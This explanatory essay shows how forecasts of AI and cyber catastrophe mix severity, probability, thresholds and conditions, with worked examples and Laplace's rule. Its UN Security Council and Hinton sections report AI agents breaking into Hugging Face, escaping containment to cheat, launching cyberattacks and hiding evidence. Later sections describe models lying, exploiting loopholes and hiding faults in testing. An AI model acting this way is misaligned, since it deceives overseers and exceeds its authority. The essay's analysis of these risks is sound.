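# Forecasts of catastrophe from AI and digital weapons: how they are made, and how a danger can be judged grave yet unlikely to happen

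## What a forecast of catastrophe says, and what it leaves open

A forecast of catastrophe is a judgement of how likely a very large harm is to happen, usually by a certain date. Scientists, company executives and government officials now make such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and about digital weapons, which are software built or used to damage, disable or take over computer systems and whatever depends on them. Some people who study these threats think the harm could be immense but do not expect it to happen, and these two views can look inconsistent.

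In February 2015, James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, briefed the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing* (Clapper, 2015), he began with cyber threats and listed criminals, extremists and hostile states that could "do great harm" if they chose to. He said the country had to be ready for a catastrophic strike, a "Cyber Armageddon", but he saw a constant and growing barrage of lesser attacks and expected it to continue. In *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), a written statement to the House of Representatives that September, he called the likelihood of a catastrophic attack from any particular actor "remote at this time".

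Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND, reached a similar position on AI in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They became less sure of this after examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. A combination of pathogens might reach nearly 100% lethality, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent industrial greenhouse gases would leave people nowhere habitable. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could. He still considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries.

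Statements like these mix two judgements. One is about danger, meaning how bad an outcome would be and how readily it could come about if certain conditions held. The other is about expected occurrence, the probability a person gives, all things considered, that the event will happen by a stated date. Vermeer's team dealt almost entirely with danger. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and left aside whether it would try. They found four requirements for success. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and keep running after society had collapsed. A reader can accept all of that and put the chance of extinction at one in ten or one in ten million, because the team did not estimate how likely the four requirements were to be met.

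*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a physicist's article published by Live Science in September 2026, also considers how likely catastrophe is. He thinks people are right to worry in theory about superintelligence, meaning AI that could outwit the humans who made it. But he does not think a war on humanity is the likely danger, because AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, and people can interrupt the supply of any of them.

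### The terms, with an example in numbers

An invented example shows how the other terms fit together. An analyst is studying an attack on a national electricity grid that would cause a blackout lasting several winter weeks. She estimates the blackout's severity at 10,000 deaths, though she could also measure severity in money or lasting damage to society. She sees a 2% chance that a hostile group will break into the grid's control system within ten years and, if one does, a 50% chance that it will cause the blackout. The 50% is a conditional probability because it assumes a group has broken in. If there is no other way to cause the blackout, its probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. The ten years are the horizon, the time within which the event must happen for the forecast to come true.

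Expected loss combines the probability with the severity:

expected loss = probability × severity = 0.01 × 10,000 deaths = 100 deaths

The figure of 100 deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions. In the analyst's simple model, the blackout either kills 10,000 people or does not occur. The average is useful for comparing dangers. Suppose she also studies a cruder attack on hospital computers, which she thinks is 90% likely over the same ten years and would kill 20 people. Its expected loss is 18 deaths. Although she expects the hospital attack and not the blackout, the blackout's expected loss is more than five times as large.

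People retelling a forecast can easily drop one of these numbers. A journalist who quotes the 50% without the condition overstates the analyst's forecast fiftyfold. The horizon matters nearly as much. If the chance of the blackout stays at 1% in every decade, the same forecast gives about 7% over seventy-five years. Clapper's "remote" had no number or date, and it applied to one attacker at a time. If twenty independent attackers each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

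Two remarks from September 2026 show the same gaps. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, agreed with him and put the chance in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. Coxon gave a time limit of about four years but no probability, since "could" fits any figure above zero. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period several years longer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summed up the researchers' warnings as a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion or one in two.

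Some sceptics dispute only how soon a catastrophe could happen. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that society must eventually face the possibility of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), but that AI firms were not very close to building anything that could cause one. Someone who holds that view could give a very low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a troubling one by 2100.

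### What people mean by "risk"

Much of the public argument uses none of these terms, only the word "risk". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguished five common technical uses of the word and illustrated each with smoking. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as the lung cancer that smokers may get, or the cause of such an event, as when smoking is called a health risk. It can be a probability, as when we say that the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. It can also be an expected loss, as when we say that the total risk from smoking is greater than from any other cause that risk analysts have examined. Finally, a decision "under risk" is one made with known probabilities, such as choosing whether to smoke, where the probabilities are well established.

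For forecasts of catastrophe, three meanings do most of the damage: the probability, the severity, and the product of the two. The use for severity alone is missing from Hansson's list, but *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* records it as a colloquial habit. Professional risk analysts usually mean the product. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces that usage to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, WASH-1400, and cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how anyone else talks. (Some philosophers would replace the probability with a measure of how little the world would have to change for the event to occur, or of how abnormal the event would be.)

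People can agree on the figures for the grid attack and still disagree about whether it is a big risk. One may say no because the chance is 1%, another may say yes because 10,000 people would die, and a third may say that 100 expected deaths make it a bigger risk than the hospital attack. The claim that AI will be this century's leading source of global risk is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that an AI catastrophe is the most probable one, the worst, or the one with the greatest expected loss. A critic who replies that such a catastrophe is very unlikely has answered only the claim about probability. In their 2015 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies ranked cyber attacks as the top danger to national security, ahead of terrorism, but judged catastrophic destruction of infrastructure unlikely, as CBS News' *Russia tops list of nation-state cyber threats against U.S* reported.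 They could do both because a ranking compares dangers without giving a probability for any of them.

The confusion also affects how people judge one another's good sense. Hansson observes that studies of "risk perception" compare the "subjective risk" people report with an "objective risk" that the researchers equate with expected loss. A respondent who was thinking of the size of the disaster may then seem to have misjudged its probability.

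Some forecasters disagree about probability even when they are forecasting the same event by the same date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%.

### How large a harm counts as a catastrophe

A forecaster who gives a probability of "catastrophe" must have in mind a threshold for how much harm qualifies. The thresholds in current use differ enormously.

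The lowest thresholds for a catastrophe are around 50 deaths. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, set the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in its survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much higher threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts about harms of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which today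 would mean more than 800 million deaths. The highest threshold is extinction. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and also futures in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined.

The chance experts give for an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how much harm counts as one. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause harm at the level of 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. A writer could therefore accurately report the panel's estimate for an AI catastrophe as 62% or as 1%.

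Vermeer's doubts are specifically about human extinction. He thinks that firing all 12,000 or so of the world's nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, and he calculates that a pathogen with 99.99% lethality would spare more than 800,000 people. Either event would still kill far more than 10% of humanity, so his doubts about extinction are no reason to think a disaster that kills billions is unlikely. Likewise, a high probability of an event that kills 50 people does not establish how likely extinction is. A consistent forecaster cannot, however, consider extinction more probable than the death of at least a tenth of humanity by the same date, because any extinction would also meet that lower threshold.

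The word "or" in these definitions needs the most care, because an event qualifies by meeting any one of the conditions. The California law sets the threshold at $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's question sets it at $100 billion or 50 deaths, and the Delphi study (a survey in which experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds) at $100 billion or a million deaths. If the financial and human losses were meant to be equivalent, the last two would imply $2 billion per death and $100,000 per death, and presumably nobody intended either rate. Most of the forecast probability may therefore come from whichever condition is easiest to meet. That may be the financial one, since $100 billion is less than five times the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. Saeri and colleagues warn that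 their own thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify.

In the main result, experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI. The University of Queensland's announcement (2026) kept this condition and made clear that a catastrophe could mean deaths, financial losses or wider damage. A reader who remembers only "10%" and "a million deaths" will take away a much more frightening forecast than the experts made, and will be unable to work out the expected number of deaths from it.

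### How AI joined the list, and who makes the forecasts

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, the established examples of global catastrophe. Digital weapons had worried officials earlier, as attackers showed that software could do damage outside the computer. The Stuxnet worm wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2010, and according to Clapper, foreign states carried out the first destructive cyber attacks on US soil in 2014, against a casino company and Sony. The case for adding AI to the list rests partly on its potential to worsen the older threats. Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use very powerful AI for attacks, including with biological weapons, or lose control of it. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that RAND researchers judged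 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI became part of the decision process. They also thought AI could transform the design of pathogens. The categories therefore overlap, since a plague designed with AI is both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe, and whether AI is the "leading" source of risk depends partly on how such cases are classified.

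The forecasters differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the threat, whether in AI, computer security or biology. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, but no one can yet check their accuracy on questions about 2100. Heads of AI companies and their researchers can see systems that the public has not seen, and they have interests of their own. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that the companies are tempted to make doomsday arguments because these help with recruitment. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Coxon gave his warning as he was leaving. Officials may draw on secret intelligence. Clapper told the senators that he could not repeat in public some matters he had discussed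 with them in closed session, so the public had his conclusion but only part of his evidence.

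## Reading what prominent figures have forecast

A famous person's forecast usually reaches the public as a single sentence, and that sentence rarely contains everything a forecast needs. Five questions help a reader find out what is missing:

1. Which event does the speaker mean, and how much harm would it do?
2. By when would it happen?
3. Does the forecast depend on a condition, such as governments failing to act?
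4. Is the statement a probability, a ranking or a warning?
5. What does the speaker know about the subject, and what might he or she gain if people believe it?

A prominent figure may give the probability of an event, or may rank one danger above others without saying how likely any of them is. He or she may also warn that something could happen, or that it will happen unless people prevent it. One speech may include all three kinds of statement, and reporters do not always distinguish them.

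The first question stays open when a forecast says only "catastrophe", because definitions of the word vary. In addition to the thresholds in the previous section, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Its examples include mass unemployment and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, so an AI catastrophe by this definition need not kill anyone. Dates matter because nobody can show that an undated forecast was wrong. People could check C. P. Snow's 1960 warning that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, or Martin Rees's bet on a biological disaster by the end of 2020, but not Leon Panetta's undated "cyber Pearl Harbor".

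### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The speakers on AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 included the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also spoke. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the evidence.

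Amodei told the council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). "Could" leaves the probability open even under poor management, and he did not say how likely poor management was. He named two dangers, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and AI capabilities outrunning developers' control. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* called both "existential threats". That was the newspaper's term, and it describes a graver harm, since a biological attack could kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects. Amodei also called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). This ranks AI above other security issues, which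 would be possible even if none of them were likely to end in disaster.

Altman's best-known line from the meeting was "We could lose control of the future to AI", but it is hard to tell which event he meant. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he contrasted a new renaissance with a new industrial revolution "of upheaval and disarray", and described a bad path on which a few people hold power and make decisions out of public view. Societies can live through an upheaval, but they might not be able to reverse a loss of control to machines. Altman also cautioned against "blind optimism" and "doomerism" and promised a "middle path", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). That phrase doesn't indicate how likely he thinks catastrophe is, since a person who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 30% could both claim to be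 in the middle.

Bengio came closest to separating how grave a danger is from how likely it is to happen. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the severity of the risks "extraordinary" but acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats, but gave no probability for any of them. His main evidence was the recent behaviour of AI agents, which had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He added that the companies had no convincing technical solution and were still making their systems more powerful.

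That behaviour is good evidence of danger, because the agents acted against instructions in ways their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence about how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, which depends on whether future agents could do far more damage and whether people could still stop them.

Bengio knew that many people suspect the companies of using frightening claims as marketing, and he replied that independent experts had validated the reports of misbehaviour. That is a sound answer about the agents' behaviour, but outside experts cannot validate an executive's forecast in the same way. The companies' interests also showed in the meeting when Amodei told the council that he believed Anthropic had the industry's best record of preventing the risks he described. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after their leaders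 called for a slower pace.

The two men may still believe what they say. An executive might fear a catastrophe but think that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, saying that it would go on without him. A company's actions are therefore weak evidence of how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is.

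Governments have interests too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global bodies. He was speaking for a country that leads in AI and wants to stay ahead. His position is about policy. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could hold it, and so could someone who thinks one fairly likely but expects a global body to do little good.

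### Hinton's "maybe a year"

On 16 September, a week before the UN meeting, Geoffrey Hinton joined a closed briefing for members of Congress. Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), drawing on NBC News, reported that when asked after the briefing how much time Congress had left, he answered "maybe a year" and said little more.

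The year in this answer is how long Hinton thinks lawmakers have to introduce safeguards. He did not forecast a disaster within a year. Writing in Greek, Fourlis (2026) kept this meaning in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reporting that perhaps a year was left to set limits. SBS's Korean headline, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), translates roughly as "without safeguards, control probably lost within a year". A reader who saw only that headline would think Hinton had given a date and a probability for losing control. SBS also reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had heard him at the briefing, spoke of the last few minutes in which people could still meaningfully control AI agents.

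Hinton gave reporters two reasons for the short deadline. The first was that people once expected superintelligence in 30 or 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and many researchers now expect it in only a few. The second was that AI had begun "designing better AI", a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he said would get out of control "unless we do something". He also called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

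The shrinking forecasts are a weaker reason than they may appear, because researchers who read the same news and talk to one another can all make the same mistake. Self-improvement would explain why the time left could be short. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, people may have less and less time to notice a problem and correct it. People disagree about how far this has gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, said two weeks later in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies. But the companies were only starting to train it to do the whole research process, he said, and he guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. Once they succeeded, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend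 on explanations written by AI to understand what was going on.

Kokotajlo's estimate is one of the clearest statements of that month because it has an event, a date and a probability, but the event is the automation of AI research. To turn his 50% into a forecast of catastrophe, one would also need the chance that automated research leads to a loss of control and the chance that the loss of control does catastrophic harm. With invented values of 20% and 50% for these, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%, with a later date than 2028 because the harm would take time to follow. Kokotajlo might well choose higher values.

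Hinton's forecast is conditional, which makes it hard to judge afterwards. If Congress passes strong safeguards and people keep control of AI, he may still have been right about what would have happened without them. "Do something" could mean anything from mandatory testing to a complete halt, so people could also disagree about whether lawmakers had met the condition.

According to SBS, John Kennedy, the only Republican lawmaker at the briefing, said there that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans would be enough to take the danger seriously. He was describing how small a probability would justify concern, not estimating the probability.

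### Yudkowsky, LeCun and the choice of an assumption

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and the claim is conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as saying that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if people built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. The title gives no date, and the condition could fail if governments banned the technology, developers found much safer methods, or superintelligence proved harder to build than expected.

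Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they favour an international halt. They explain why people there expect catastrophe. Engineers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line, because an automated training process sets the model's billions or trillions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or give it a chosen goal by adjusting them by hand. Today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If it killed everyone, developers could not learn from the failure as they normally do.

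A reader can accept nearly all of this and still give a low probability of extinction by a particular date. Suppose she thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and that there is a 5% chance that anyone will build it that way by 2035. The probability of extinction by this route is then 0.95 × 0.05, or slightly under 5%. Someone who agreed with her about the danger but put the chance of building it by 2035 at 60% would get 57%.

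Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, rejects more of the argument. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI will soon be powerful enough to endanger humanity was "complete B.S.". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its models openly and had reason to fear strict regulation. He later left to found a company that takes a different approach to AI, so he too stands to gain if people accept his view of current systems.

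One reason he gives is that language models, which learn mostly from text, lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a real grasp of the physical world, and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build goals and limits into advanced systems as they develop them, much as they gradually made jet engines safe.

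The technical reason supports doubt about the near future more than doubt about the whole century, because LeCun himself expects machines to surpass humans eventually. Its strongest form is also harder to maintain now that agents have carried out coordinated attacks on their own, which takes some ability to plan. The reason about motives matters more in the long run, and it contradicts what Scher and colleagues say about training. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is reasonable if engineers can choose an advanced system's goals and check that it has them. Otherwise it fails, because the system, unlike a jet engine, might try to hide its faults during testing. Evidence on whether engineers can do this would help a reader decide between the two sides.

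### Figures for "p(doom)"

A few prominent figures have estimated the probability that AI leads to disaster, which people call "p(doom)". Lists of famous people's percentages circulate widely online. These lists show who has given a number, but readers have to check the original statement to learn what the percentage refers to.

Two of the most copied figures date from 2023. Bengio said there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. The numbers are similar, but they may refer to different outcomes. Bengio's "catastrophic" might include disasters from which humanity would recover, and Amodei's phrase might cover a collapse that leaves billions alive. Neither quotation includes a date by which the catastrophe would happen. Even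 so, neither man could consistently give these odds and call the danger remote.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more complete forecast in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at about one in ten over the next hundred years, and told readers to take his estimates as rough orders of magnitude. His figure allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the danger, whereas the experts in the previous section's Delphi study assumed no new safeguards specific to AI. Ord would presumably have given a higher number under that assumption. Much like Hinton and Yudkowsky, he reasons that humanity controls its own future because of its mental abilities and may lose that control to systems with greater abilities and different aims.

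Ord does not build AI and had no company to promote, but he has spent much of his career studying existential risk. People who choose to study a danger probably took it seriously to begin with, and their work matters more if the danger is serious. This is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it does not show that his estimate of one in ten is too high.

### How AI can lead a list of improbable disasters

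Scher and colleagues quote three company leaders to show that the industry understands the danger, but only Amodei gives a probability, 10–25%. Altman ranked the danger, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk warned US state governors in 2017 that AI "is a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

Altman's sentence comes from his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and his next remark there is much less famous. He wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but were unlikely to kill every human, which superintelligence could do. He therefore ranked superintelligence first for its severity, while judging other threats more probable. Someone who reads only the quotation could easily think he meant that superintelligence was the most likely disaster.

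The claim that AI will define global risk this century is also a ranking, since it puts AI above pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A danger can rank first and still be unlikely, as Ord's estimates show. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put the total from all sources at about 1 in 6, so on his figures the century will most likely pass without an existential catastrophe.

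A ranking of risks doesn't show how large each risk is. Dividing all of Ord's estimates by 100 would give AI one chance in a thousand and leave the order unchanged. A sceptic with those numbers and a very worried person with much higher ones could both sign the statement that AI is the leading existential risk. The share of total risk that panels of forecasters assign to AI doesn't show the size of the risk either, because a large share of a small total is still small.

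A critic can dispute the order, perhaps because they think engineered pandemics are worse, or accept it and say that all the probabilities are tiny. Rankings can still help a government with a fixed budget for preventing disasters decide which to work on first, because it sometimes has better information about the order than about the probabilities themselves.

### Digital weapons

Hugging Face's Delangue told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." This is a reason to doubt that catastrophe will happen, since the tools that help attackers also help defenders. He concluded that the world needs open-source AI, which his company exists to distribute. According to Mint, he also said that his staff used a Chinese model during the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. We can't infer much from one technology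 company's successful defence about how a hospital or water utility with older systems and fewer experts would fare.

The two most often repeated claims about digital weapons are older. One came in May 2017, when Warren Buffett, the investor who led Berkshire Hathaway, told its shareholders that cyber attacks were the "number one problem with mankind". He ranked the danger but gave no date or probability and specified no particular attack. He admitted in the same answer that he did not know much about the subject. His company is a large insurer, which gives him some knowledge of disasters and an interest in how people price them.

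Buffett was much more exact when he wrote as an insurer. In a letter to shareholders published in February 2018, he put the chance of a US mega-catastrophe causing $400 billion or more of insured losses at about 2% a year, and added that nobody knew the correct probability. His estimate covers disasters of any cause, so it is not a forecast about digital weapons, but it shows that someone who only ranks dangers in one place may give a complete forecast in another.

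Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Russian security company that bears his name, told a conference in Tel Aviv in June 2012 that he feared cyber terrorism would be "the end of the world as we know it", Reuters reported. His company had just uncovered Flame, an elaborate spying program found on computers in the Middle East, so he had seen evidence that few others had. He also sold protection against such programs. He argued that countries without the skill to write software like Flame could hire or kidnap people who had it, and he wanted governments to agree on limits. His phrase is too vague to identify a particular event, and might mean mass deaths or only the end of a period in which people could trust their computers.

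Thomas Rid, then a scholar of war at King's College London, took the other side in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book the next year. He used the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of an act of war, which must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. Rid went through the known cyber attacks and found none that met all three conditions. He classed the politically motivated ones as sabotage (Stuxnet, for example), espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. He concluded that cyber war had never happened, was not happening, and was unlikely to happen.

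Rid and Kaspersky forecast different events, although Rid's title sounds like a reply to Kaspersky. If a government carried out the grid attack in the earlier example, killing 10,000 people, to force another government to surrender territory, it would be an act of war by Rid's definition, and his forecast would be wrong. The same attack by criminals seeking a ransom would not count as war, however many people died, because it would have no political purpose. Rid's argument is therefore not evidence that large criminal attacks are unlikely. John Stone disputed Rid's definition in a 2013 reply, *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, arguing that an act of war requires force but need not kill anyone, so an attack that only wrecks machines could qualify.

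Kaspersky and Rid also disagreed on a practical question, how easily digital weapons spread. Kaspersky feared that others would soon match the states that wrote the first ones. Rid thought that the most destructive weapons had to be tailored to a single target, which takes detailed intelligence about the equipment there, and that attackers could not easily reuse them elsewhere. Rid's argument is a good reason to expect fewer disasters than one would predict from the number of hostile hackers. Capable AI agents may weaken that argument, since they could do much of the tailoring that once required a team of specialists.

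Even people who are very worried about AI do not usually expect digital weapons alone to wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues list large-scale cyberattacks among the dangers that could lead to unprecedented catastrophes, but write that humanity "can probably survive them". Such attacks may still rank among the gravest problems facing mankind in terms of expected loss, but neither Buffett nor Kaspersky gave the figures to support that claim.

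### Six statements compared

The table applies the five questions to six of these statements, with the newest first. A blank means that the speaker did not say.

| Statement | Which event | By when | On what condition | Probability, ranking or warning | Knowledge and interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, UN Security Council, September 2026 | A risk to humanity as a whole | | People manage AI poorly | Warning | Sees unreleased models; runs a company that sells AI |
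| Hinton, after briefing Congress, September 2026 | AI out of control | | No effective action, with about a year left to take it | Warning | Pioneer of neural networks; left Google in 2023 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Human extinction | | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Probability, close to certainty but without a figure | Long-standing researchers on AI risk; campaign for a halt |
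| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within a hundred years | None; allows for expected efforts to reduce the risk | Probability, about 1 in 10 | Philosopher of existential risk; does not build AI |
| Buffett, May 2017 | | | | Ranking, cyber attacks first | Insurer; said he did not know much about cyber |
| Rid, 2012 | Cyber war, as a violent, coercive and political act | | | Probability, "unlikely" but without a figure | Scholar of war; known for this thesis |

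## Estimating from how often such things have happened

The most direct way to turn a warning into a probability is to count how often similar events have happened. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate. Forecasters with the best track records usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses pandemics as an example. The forecaster first defines the event, here a pandemic that kills more than 3% of the world's population. She then chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to search for such events, such as Wikipedia's list of epidemics. That list contains three such pandemics, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century, which gives an average of about one every 620 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more between 2026 and 2100 is about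 11%. A lower threshold, such as 0.1% of the population, would include Covid-19 and raise the estimate.

The last step is to correct for a short or patchy record. Sevilla and Erdil leave out the first pandemic, the Antonine Plague, because nobody knows how long people had gone without a great pandemic before it, and a record that starts with a pandemic is bound to contain one. They also add an imaginary pandemic, because otherwise an event that doesn't appear in the record would be given a probability of zero. Here the two corrections cancel out, so the estimate stays at 11%.

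### Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened

AI has never caused human extinction, so dividing the number of past cases by the number of years gives an estimate of zero. In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way to avoid an estimate of zero. His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same chance of happening every year and that, because we know nothing about that chance, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

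Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball, which stops at a random point on the table, and its distance from the left edge represents the unknown yearly chance of the event. They then roll another ball for each year, and the event happens in any year whose ball stops to the left of the first. After n years without the event, all n balls lie to the right of the first. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the left-to-right order, and the event happens only if it takes the leftmost. So the chance of the event next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of another year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

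For a longer forecast, we multiply the chances of successive quiet years, and each quiet year makes the record one year longer:

chance of m quiet years = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that the quiet ends:

chance of at least one event in the next m years = m/(n + m + 1)

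A forecast from 2026 to 2100 covers 74 years, so m = 74. Suppose the record begins in 1946, when the public first saw ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer. Then n = 80, and the chance that computers wipe out humanity by 2100 is 74/155, or about 48%. A forecaster who sees computers as one more human invention may start the record 2,000 years ago, since no invention has wiped out humanity in that time either, and get 74/2,075, or about 3.6%. Counting from the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago, gives 0.025%, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives about 94%.

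None of the four records contains an extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule always gives an even chance that a quiet period of n years will last at least another n + 1 years. The only information about computers in the 48% is therefore how long they have existed.

Laplace knew that his rule was only for people with no other information. He applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises, but added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident that it will rise again, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026). Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, lists John Venn and John Maynard Keynes among the later critics who ridiculed the rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*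 (2011) repeats an example of its misuse, in which a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and a man of 80 has a higher chance, 81/82.

The answer also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3, but if each year counts as a trial, it is 10/21. As the units shrink, the answer approaches m/(n + m), which is 1/2 here, and they recommend using this limit. The correction is small for a long record, and it moves the 80-year figure from 47.7% to 48.1%.

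### Which past events resemble an AI catastrophe?

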